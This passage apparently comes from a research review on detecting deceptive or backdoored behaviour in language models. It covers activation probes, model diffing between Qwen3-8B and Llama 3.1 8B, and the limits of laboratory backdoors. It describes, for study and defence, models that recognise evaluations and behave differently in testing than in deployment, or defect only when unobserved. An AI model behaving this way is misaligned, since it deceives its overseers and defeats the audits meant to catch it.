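An activation test is possible in principle because the weights are available from the public model page, *GLM-5.3*. Researchers would need many transcripts with and without the reasoning, preferably from the same prompts. They would have to read the activations before the reasoning is written; otherwise, a detector could just recognize words such as "training". They would also need snapshots from before and during reinforcement learning to see when the signal developed. Most importantly, they would need cases where the reasoning changed what the model did. Without those cases, they could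 build a detector for thinking about training, but not for defection.

Labeling the transcripts could be difficult. OpenAI found that during reinforcement learning, some of its models came to reason about tests and rewards so elaborately that researchers struggled to tell whether a model thought it was being evaluated. A model may consider several possibilities at once, or correctly recognize a test but misjudge what it rewards. Researchers don't have this problem with a laboratory trigger, because they know which prompts contain it.

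### The case for and against transfer

Anthropic's interpretability researchers are among the more hopeful. After the Sonnet 4.5 audit, they said they expected the same combination of diffing, suppression and probing to help find other ways that models behave differently in tests and in deployment, including strategic deception. They recommended making such audits a standard part of testing before release.

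Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that model diffing can find "unknown unknowns", behaviors that nobody thought to test for. Their best evidence comes from differences between models they had not altered. They compared Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary web text and chats, and found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen and one for American exceptionalism in Llama. Steering with the Qwen feature turned censorship of sensitive Chinese topics on and off, so the method had found a behavior that depends on the topic. Activation-matched fine-tuning, by contrast, gave only weak signals of this censorship.

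The result is evidence that the method transfers to conditions that occur in ordinary text. Political topics are common in web pages and chats, so the crosscoder had many examples to learn from. If a model defects only when it is confident that nobody is watching, the text an auditor collects might never include that condition. The comparison also worked between models with different training histories, which are more likely than two snapshots of the same model to differ in whether they have a disposition.

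MacDiarmid and colleagues and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues warn that the laboratory backdoors may have been unusually easy to detect, so the signal might not appear in a model that nobody backdoored. Dubiński and colleagues add that someone who doesn't know which training data was harmful is unlikely to guess the cues that bring out the resulting behavior. Their argument concerns behavioral tests, but it applies equally to any activation method that needs prompts containing the cue.

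Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also treats context-dependent bad behavior as harder to rule out. It argues that severe misalignment affecting a model's behavior everywhere would very likely have been noticed. For severe misalignment that appears only in some contexts, it argues instead that the expected harm is low, and it lists as a limitation that such misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects.
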